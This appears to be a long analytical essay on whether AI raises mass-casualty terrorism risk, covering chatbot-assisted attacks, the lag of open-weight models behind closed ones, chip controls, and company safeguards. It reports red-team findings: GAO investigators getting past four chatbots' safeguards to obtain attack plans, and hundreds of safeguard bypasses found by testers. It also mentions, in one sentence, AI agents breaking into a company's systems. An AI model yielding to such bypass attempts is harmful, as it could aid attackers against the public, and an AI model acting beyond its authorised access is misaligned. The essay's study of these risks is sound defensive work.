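Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that the company tests its models against before release. A model has reached *CB-1* if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached *CB-2* if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

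CB-1 is the more relevant threshold for a loner who wants to kill many people and does not care about surviving, since he does not need to invent anything new. CB-2 is more relevant to a well-funded team that already has competent scientists. Such a team could still be dangerous if its leaders wanted mass death, and Aum Shinrikyo had enough money to fund one.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged Opus 5.5 to be about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" placed above the CB-1 threshold, and it wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes. The CB-1 classification is therefore a decision to apply the stronger safeguards in case the model is dangerous. This is sensible when the possible harm is so large, but it doesn't show that the model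 helps beginners make weapons, or how many more of them would succeed.

Anthropic gives more specific reasons for its judgement on CB-2. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that went unnoticed by users who were not experts in the subject. Hong and colleagues describe similar trouble, which would affect a loner more than a trained team because the loner has nobody to catch the errors.

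In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast, less expensive model built for large volumes of routine work, and treated it as meeting CB-1 too. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, without the human experts and participants it uses for its leading models, so this judgement is even less direct. But it suggests that smaller, cheaper models soon become able to give the kind of help that worries Anthropic.

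*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with more. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its claims about chemical and biological weapons, although it had given outsiders access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

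The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because the model can do the work itself during the test, without a beginner having to carry out its answer by hand. ExploitGym, one of the tests Anthropic reports, requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack inside a test environment. Success there is still little evidence that a model could help cause mass death, since an attacker would have to find a real system whose failure would kill people and get past its defenders.

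### Two attackers who used a chatbot

Two men who died carrying out attacks in the United States in 2025 had asked a chatbot for help. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, moments before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. According to police, he wrote in notes on his phone that the attack was a wake-up call for the country and not terrorism, and that he needed to free his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken.

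The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said on 7 January that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion, and that he knew of no earlier case in the United States. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had provided information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts. The device showed no sign that AI had made Livelsberger more capable. He had had a long military career, and an official from the federal agency that investigates explosives said the device was less sophisticated than one would expect from someone with his experience.

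Guy Edward Bartkus is closer to the omnicidal actor of the earlier sections. The 25-year-old died on 17 May when his car exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. In a recording that investigators linked to him, he said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had asked for his consent. Writings linked to him argued that it would be better if sentient life ended, and mentioned the negative utilitarianism described earlier. His bomb badly damaged the building, but the clinic said the embryos stored there were safe.

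An FBI affidavit in the criminal case against Bartkus's alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, states that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives. It also alleges that Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him large amounts of chemicals and stayed at his home for about two weeks while the two experimented. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial has tested these allegations. If they are true, Bartkus got answers to questions from the chatbot, and materials and companionship from Park. The police could have stopped the plot by noticing the purchases, regardless of the chatbot's answers.

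We can't tell from either case how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same man would have done without it. Attackers built vehicle bombs for decades before chatbots existed, and in both cases only the attacker died. The cases are better evidence about demand, because in both a man who had stopped caring about his own life turned to a chatbot with practical questions, as other people do.

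The same has happened in at least one organised plot. CSIS cites a report that Indian investigators, in charges filed over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, accused a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of learning about weapons from YouTube and ChatGPT. Here too, the chatbot was one source among several, and the weapon was conventional.

### An organisation that means to survive

Boko Haram uses AI much more systematically than either of the American attackers did. Antonia Juelich reports in the online publication Lawfare that former members she interviewed in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 said the group had begun using AI years before.

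The specialised AI units described earlier suit a movement that intends to last, because one good answer from an AI can help many fighters and be reused in later attacks. Someone who plans to die in their only attack can use AI only while preparing for it.

Juelich's interviews are the most detailed evidence available on how an armed group uses AI in practice. They show that a group can build its own structure around ordinary commercial models. However, former members may exaggerate a movement's abilities or not know how well its units worked, and the interviews include no count of attacks that failed before AI and succeeded with it. They also do not show that Boko Haram has used AI to seek mass death, which would conflict with its wish to rule territory and its people.

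### Gradual change or a sharp break?

Byman and Subrahmanian, in their 2026 brief for CSIS, expect AI to make terrorism incrementally worse, with "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". They think it will matter most in propaganda, recruitment and the day-to-day running of groups. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, makes a basic mistake or can't organise what he needs, and advice from a model doesn't remove those problems. They add that an attacker seeking biological weapons would also have difficulty getting materials, a laboratory and tacit knowledge.

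Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for nihilistic individuals, cults and others who want mass death, whom they call "a bigger danger". Most terrorist groups have supporters whom they would not want a plague to kill, but these attackers have no such people to consider. They also have little to lose from a failed experiment, so the difficulty of the work is the main thing holding them back. The main dispute is therefore about how quickly AI reduces that difficulty, which the laboratory trial tried to measure.

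AI could also affect how many people want to attack. Byman and Subrahmanian describe chatbots that could act as recruiter, mentor or confidant, agreeing with a lonely person's grievances for months and encouraging him to act. A despairing loner might need such encouragement, though Juelich's commanders did not. The brief cautions that most isolated people never become violent and most people who see extremist material reject it. There is no figure yet for this effect comparable to the 1.4 from the laboratory. If the effect exists, it would increase the number of attempts, and AI's help with the work would make each attempt more likely to succeed, so the two effects would multiply.

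The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* also supports the gradual view, arguing that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical. But it traces modern terrorism partly to dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, and to faster printing and the telegraph. Terrorists adopted these technologies from others once industry had made them cheap and dependable. So even terrorists who are cautious about new technology can take part in a sudden change if others do the inventing. Chatbots are already cheap and easy to use, but the laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 they were not yet reliable enough for difficult biology.

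Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, expect AI to do some harm but not to cause chaos. They think technology that makes planning easier is especially useful to people who act in the name of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State without belonging to either. These people have no experienced organiser to consult, and neither do most loners who are indifferent to their own survival.

The case for a sharp break depends on how AI models will develop. Amodei's fear of a disturbed loner with a virologist's ability assumes that AI will soon make up for most of what the loner lacks. Novices with AI outscored experts on two virology-related exams, which fits that fear, but the laboratory results do not, at least for the models of mid-2025. AI's effect could also stay small for years and then grow quickly, because when an attack requires several difficult steps, almost no attempts succeed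 until the hardest step becomes easier. A lack of successful attacks so far would not show how close that point is.

### Are the tests looking at the right attacker?

Researchers at RAND have complained that tests focus too much on people making viruses alone. The complaint has some merit, because both experiments described above studied people with little training in biology who worked alone, and both concentrated on viruses. Someone with some of the necessary skills might gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they could recognise its mistakes. A small group could divide the work. Neither experiment tested these cases, although Hong and colleagues found that prior experience made no clear difference within their group of near-beginners.

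Past attacks also suggest that attackers are more likely to use conventional weapons than viruses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire experts in terrorism. It also argues that a major attack planned with AI could lead to hurried, heavy-handed regulation even if the weapon were conventional. That is a reason for companies to care about conventional attacks, but testing should probably cover both kinds, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than a truck bomb, even though it is a less likely weapon.

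Other tests have been broader. The Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models and judged that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift. Popular chatbots also produced plans for attacks in covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office. Tech Against Terrorism used "uplift" more loosely than Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. It judged whether an answer looked useful, whereas they compared what people achieved with and without AI.

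The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper sketches two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

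Falsifiable predictions are useful in this dispute because each side can fit most events into its own account. Someone who expects gradual change can treat every small attack as confirmation, and someone who expects a sharp break can always say that it has not come yet. But predictions about how the first major attack will happen can be checked only after such an attack, when they could help investigators judge which mistakes mattered. To learn beforehand whether the danger is growing, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

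## Do controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons offer a model for AI?

Governments already try to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling the materials needed to make them, such as enriched uranium, certain chemicals and dangerous microbes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes a detailed case for treating AI the same way. They argue that states can restrain one another's intent because each has something to lose, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so states have to limit their capabilities instead.

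### Why threats work better between states

The part of the plan that concerns states is called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others by building a far more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They might start with spying and hidden interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres physically only as a last resort. A government that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this situation is already the default, because the largest data centres are easy to find and very hard to defend.

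The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other in reply to an attack. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, because sabotage would make a rival's AI project fail.

MAIM still needs a rational opponent, a government that believes the threat and cares enough about losing its project, or about the conflict that might follow, to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key players already believe in it, and warns that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". The paper also predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must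 be able to monitor and sabotage the other's work, although states could strengthen both abilities.

Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer has no data centre to sabotage, and if they expect to die, the threat of a wider conflict is unlikely to deter them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that MAIM works only while rational actors alone have the most destabilising capabilities. Deterrence between states therefore depends partly on keeping those capabilities from everyone else.

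They divide states from rogue actors too sharply. They count small pariah states as rogue actors, but the rulers of those states usually want very much to survive. Terrorist organisations also have donors and sponsors whom threats can deter. The argument is strongest for an attacker who is alone or wants everyone dead.

### What would states control?

The plan has three levers against rogue actors: compute security, information security and AI security.

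*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and compute security means knowing where the most advanced chips are. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Trusted firms exempt from licensing would still have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and would check that discarded chips had been destroyed.

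Changes to a chip's built-in software would reduce smuggling without stopping it completely. A chip could calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, so a smuggled chip could switch itself off. Chips could also require regular digital authorisation to keep working. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present these measures as a supplement to export controls.

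The argument for focusing controls on chips is that more compute generally produces a more capable model. Analyses cited in support of this found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its results on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can find them, which they cannot do with an algorithm.

*Information security* protects a model's weights and the research behind them from theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would aim to keep out well-funded terrorists and prevent theft by insiders, but not to stop spies from the most capable states. Meeting that higher standard could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

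Some insiders might release a model because they believe everyone should have it. Like suicide attackers, they may have accepted the punishment in advance. Limiting how many employees can copy the weights is therefore safer than relying on the threat of prison.

*AI security* covers the safeguards on a model that people can already use, such as filters and checks on customers.

### How close is the comparison?

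Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare. Al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts support this claim, because the group had money and a sympathetic nuclear scientist but apparently never got the material for a bomb. The other cases support it less well. Aum Shinrikyo produced sarin, and the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, came from an insider.

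*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an article on an internet forum, suggests why controls might work better on some weapons than on others. Materials and heavy industry are the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon. Controls on ingredients matter a great deal for the deadliest chemical weapons. The main obstacle to biological weapons and cyberattacks is expertise, which AI can supply. AI might also weaken chemical controls by helping people find substitutes that no government has thought to restrict.

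The article probably goes too far in treating the cost of a laboratory and a starting microbe as minor. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nearly all the beginners failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory, materials and advice from AI. The distinction is still useful because it suggests that AI will leave nuclear controls mostly intact while weakening protections that rely on knowledge being rare.

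The table compares the things that governments control, or might control. Its entries are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Very scarce | Some are restricted, others are ordinary industrial goods | Some are rare, others occur in nature | Few firms can make the best ones | Scarce until release, then unlimited |
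| Ease of detection | Fairly easy, especially at the plants that make it | Moderate, because sales leave records | Hard | Easy in a large data centre, hard for a single chip | Very hard |
| Ease of copying | Impossible | Impossible, though chemists can make more | Easy in skilled hands, because they reproduce | Impossible without an advanced factory | Trivial |
| Civilian use | Energy and research | Very wide | Medicine and research | Very wide | Very wide |
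| Number of holders | Few | Many companies | Many laboratories | Many, but large data centres hold most of the computing power | One company, or anyone |
| Trend in cost | Still very high | Often low already | Falling for the tools needed to work with them | Falling for the same computing power | Falling fast for the same ability |

The controls used for weapons materials suit chips fairly well, because chips are scarce physical objects made in a small number of factories. However, chips differ from uranium, which is used up in each bomb. A company needs a vast number of chips to train a leading AI model, but a user can then run a copy with far fewer. Chips are therefore more like the plant that enriches uranium, and the model's weights are like the uranium, except that anyone who has a copy of the weights can make another.

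Controls on chips mainly affect who can train a powerful model. They restrict a lone attacker much less, because he doesn't need to train a model and can rent computing time instead of smuggling chips. His access depends largely on what developers do with the weights. Information security protects the weights from theft, but it has no effect if a company chooses to publish them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

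Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at about three months.

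The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, that open models lag four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyberattack capability. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

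A later Epoch estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, for open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

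These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A joint British and American evaluation soon supported that caution, finding that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

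Open models may also lag further behind than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months rather than four. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual tests run every model in a simple, standard setup, without the specialised software people use with these models in practice. None of the cyber results show how far open models lag in biology, and AISI acknowledges this limit in its own tests.

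An open model can be close to the leading closed models in capability but have weaker safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models in cyber and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, one of the closed models, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". By this standard, an open model several months behind can be more useful to an attacker than the best closed one.

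The same article reports that testers also found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two closed models. But the company that runs a closed model can fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can do either, and the developer can no longer see how people use the model.

Some monitoring is still possible, because many people use open models through a hosting company rather than on their own machines. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that these hosts should look for patterns of abuse, as the leading AI companies do. He accepts that this would not stop terrorists who run a model themselves, but thinks it might slow them down. Fishman once led Facebook's counterterrorism work and now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI firms, a commercial interest he acknowledges.

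### What falling costs change

Controls on chips are also weaker if an attacker needs only a few ordinary ones. According to a 2025 finding in Epoch's list, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. To stop attackers from running such models, a government that relied on tracking hardware would have to track gaming computers.

The cost of using a model is also falling. For short cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times the $0.28 average with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. The comparison uses advertised prices and covers only these easier tasks. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best of its time.

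*AI and Cheap Weapons* uses the term "proliferation by default" for the way dangerous abilities spread simply because AI gets cheaper, unless somebody intervenes. This matters most for cyberattacks, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts and each one costs money. It matters less for biology, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and months of practice, so reducing the price of advice from twelve dollars to thirty cents makes little difference.

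Fishman points out that many terrorists don't need the best model. A group willing to hit the wrong person can use a less precise weapon than an army would accept, so a cheap open model may be good enough to guide a drone. The lag between open models and the best ones gives little protection against such attacks.

### What does a delay of months buy?

A delay of a few months will rarely stop a patient attacker. The plot that led to the attacks of 11 September took about five years. Someone who waits four months for an open model loses little, and if he waits longer he gets a better one. Delay may save lives when a would-be attacker's despair is temporary, but otherwise its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

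The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model whose safeguards stop every attacker. Once an open model has the same ability, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a month. Defenders need 12 months from the day the closed model appears to cut that to 0.1 per cent. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first two years.

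| Lag before an open model has the ability | If nobody prepares | If defenders finish in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 12% |
| 4 months | 18% | 8.8% |
| 7 months | 16% | 6.0% |
| 12 months | 11% | 1.2% |

If nobody prepares, a four-month lag before the open model arrives lowers the risk over two years by about three percentage points, and makes almost no difference to the risk over a much longer period. If defenders use the lag to prepare and it lasts long enough for them to finish, it cuts the risk tenfold. A four-month lag cuts it by less than a third, because two thirds of the work remains when the open model arrives.

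The value of a lag therefore depends on how quickly defenders can act. The developers of a web browser can fix a flaw and send out an update within weeks, so a lag of four to seven months gives them enough time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang contrast such software with the systems that run power and water supplies, which may go without updates for years because operators cannot interrupt them or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Many waterworks would need much longer than four to seven months to fix a flaw.

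In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. The developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An open model can therefore exploit a flaw in the short time between the publication of a fix and the arrival of the update, however far the model lags behind the best closed one.

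### Could developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

One proposal for open models is to remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on the most harmful viruses, from their training data. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned such material, and someone with the model's weights can often undo that training. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less.

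But anyone with the weights can train the model further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that people could use virology publications to add such knowledge to an open model, and that later improvements can make a model much more capable than it seemed in its developer's tests before release. Leaving material out is therefore most useful against beginners, who may not know which publications matter or how to train a model, and less useful against a team with a biologist and a programmer.

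Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also hinder vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge. In cybersecurity, removal may hardly be possible, because a program that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open models, but that several together could reduce the risk.

### The case for openness

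Open models have advantages. AISI notes that an organisation can run one without sending its data to an AI company, and can adapt it to its own work. The developer can't later change or withdraw the organisation's copy, so the organisation can rely on it. Some AI safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't adapt within a week the way a criminal gang can.

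Some opponents of controls also make a political argument, that restricting chips and weights would concentrate power in a few hands. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share some of this concern, since they oppose letting one state monopolise advanced AI, but they reject the view that developers should release everything. They acknowledge that open weights bring clear benefits and want to ban them only for models above a certain level of danger, such as one with the ability of an expert virologist.

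A narrow ban of this kind would preserve most of the benefits of releasing models. A bank or school that wants a private model doesn't need one with a virologist's expertise. Keeping a model closed also leaves the developer free to release it later, which matters because a release can't be undone.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached that level. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that by early 2025 some leading models outscored experts on several virology tests. If such tests define the limit, an open model a few months behind the leaders in 2026 has probably passed it. But test scores are a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves suggest measuring dangerous ability through supervised trials with amateurs. These trials take months, however, and the model may already be public by the time one ends.

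A ban would also have to cover almost everybody. Suppose five companies can each build a model above the limit, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold their models is only 33 per cent (0.8^5), and a single release would make such a model available to everyone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that rival states will cooperate out of self-interest to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The United States and Russia cooperated in this way after the Soviet Union collapsed, when an American programme helped to secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons, which no government wants terrorists to have. This argument applies more easily to chips than to model weights, because governments do not yet agree that open models are similarly dangerous. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights, although he also stresses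 human control over AI.

### Nonproliferation or resilience?

If some dangerous models are going to spread anyway, governments might do better to prepare for them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that nonproliferation is brittle and resilience is the better aim. Resilience here covers measures that prevent attacks from succeeding or limit the damage.

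A society that relied only on keeping dangerous models secret would have brittle protection. Secrecy could work well until a single leak or release ended it for good, leaving the society with no other defense. A leak would be much less serious if other protections were already in place.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by Nicholas Generous, Brian Cook and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supports the pessimistic half of this argument. They write that preventing access to what AI can teach "seems impossible at the moment", because safeguards break easily, open models are close behind the leading ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. One alternative they discuss resembles civil defence. If the government expected many people to be able to make chemical or biological weapons, it could pay to keep countermeasures around the country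 ready for rapid use.

Resilience also works against attackers who are indifferent to their own survival. A water system that can run safely without its computers is protected from such attackers just as it is from a criminal gang or a storm.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. A new disease can spread much faster than a treatment can be developed, and a defender of old infrastructure has to fix every weakness while an attacker needs only one. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American project to intercept nuclear missiles that never produced a reliable defence despite heavy spending. On this view, societies should share a technology widely when it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it when it helps attackers more and the possible harm is catastrophic.

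They also deny that governments have to choose. They describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This answers the objection that nonproliferation is brittle, but only if somebody makes those preparations. Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that governments will, because governments have historically been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear.

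How much to rely on restricting access to AI models, and how much on resilience, depends on how much harm a single failure could do. Cyberattacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and defenders can learn from each one, so resilience suits them well. The advantage of keeping a model closed also lasts only months. The first successful attack with a contagious disease could kill millions of people, so defenders may have no smaller failures to learn from. For that threat, it makes sense to withhold the most capable models for as long as possible, even if the restriction is certain to fail eventually.

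## Can AI companies find and stop such a user in time?

A company that runs its own model can refuse to answer an attacker, investigate his account, close it or call the police. It can't do any of this to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. When an attacker does use the company's service, its safeguards have to stop someone who doesn't fear the consequences before he gets what he needs.

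### Which safeguards depend on fear?

The usual safeguards range from refusing a request to calling the police. Some only block an attacker, while others may also frighten him.

| Safeguard | What the company does | What it blocks | What a user might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The answer | Nothing |
| Filters | Runs separate programs that check each request and each answer | The answer | Nothing |
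| Account monitoring | Looks for patterns across a user's conversations | Nothing, until somebody acts on the finding | Discovery |
| Identity check | Asks for proof of who the user is | People the company has a reason to exclude | Being traced |
| Trusted access | Gives the most sensitive abilities only to vetted users | Everyone without approval | Losing a career or a licence |
| Suspension | Closes the account | Further answers | Losing the service |
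| Report to police | Passes on the user's name and conversations | The attack, if officers arrive in time | Arrest and prosecution |

Blocking works whether or not the attacker wants to live, but the fears in the last column mostly restrain people with something to lose. The fear of discovery is a partial exception, because a loner who expects to die may still worry that somebody will stop him before he attacks.

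Instead of blocking an answer, a filter can send the question to a less capable model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes how Anthropic's safeguards do this with some cybersecurity questions put to its Fable model. Filters can also catch harmful answers that the model should have refused to give. If a model wrongly answers one harmful request in ten, and the filter misses one harmful answer in ten, only one request in a hundred gets past both, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because a request that gets past the model may get past the filter for the same reason.

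Identity checks let a company exclude some people and make the remaining users traceable. Traceability doesn't deter someone who expects to die, because he doesn't mind if the police learn his name the next day. Exclusion can still stop him, but only if the company already has a reason to exclude him. An identity check on Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas attacker, would only have confirmed that he was a special forces soldier.

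Trusted access requires users to show a good reason for wanting the ability, such as a job in a vaccine laboratory, so it can work even when the company knows nothing bad about them. This makes it a strong barrier to a loner with no institution behind him, but a weak one to an insider. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have qualified for any such scheme.

Suspending the user's account stops further help, but he keeps the information he already has. A report to the police is the only measure on the list that can stop an attacker who no longer needs the chatbot, since officers can seize his materials or detain him. Both measures have to be taken while he is still preparing. Once he has attacked and died, a ban or prosecution can't affect him, though prosecutors may still be able to charge an accomplice.

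### Twelve hours with four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814). Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

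All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time. Each platform suggested a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours. GAO does not disclose which platform produced which plan.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they judged the plans largely viable but added that a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* also mentions mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked, and a proposed date when the expected event wasn't taking place.

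GAO's tests are good evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards of all four products at that time, but much weaker evidence of how much the products would help that person. GAO ran one test on each platform and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and that the results do not allow a comparison between companies. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, which a professional investigator can probably do better than a man in despair.

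Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group without AI, so it could not measure uplift. GAO conceded part of this in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, saying that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet. But it argued that the chatbots did in hours what could have taken weeks or months. The hours come from the tests, but the weeks and months are an estimate, because GAO did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine.

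If the estimate is roughly right, chatbots remove much of the delay in which a despairing person might change his mind or alarm a relative, but he still has to get the materials and build the weapon.

The companies replied that they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI thought that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and Astra refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Replaying old requests is also an easy test, because a real attacker will try something different after a refusal.

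SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently, and that the paid American accounts used in the tests were lower risk than free or foreign ones. A payment usually leaves a name, so this may be sensible for ordinary crime, but someone who expects to die has little reason to hide his name. Both men who used a chatbot before dying in attacks in 2025 were Americans living in the United States.

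Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable because GAO can share its methods privately with the companies that need to fix the weaknesses.

### Answers against suspensions

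The GAO tests also show that the companies reacted only after a real attacker would have read the answers. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

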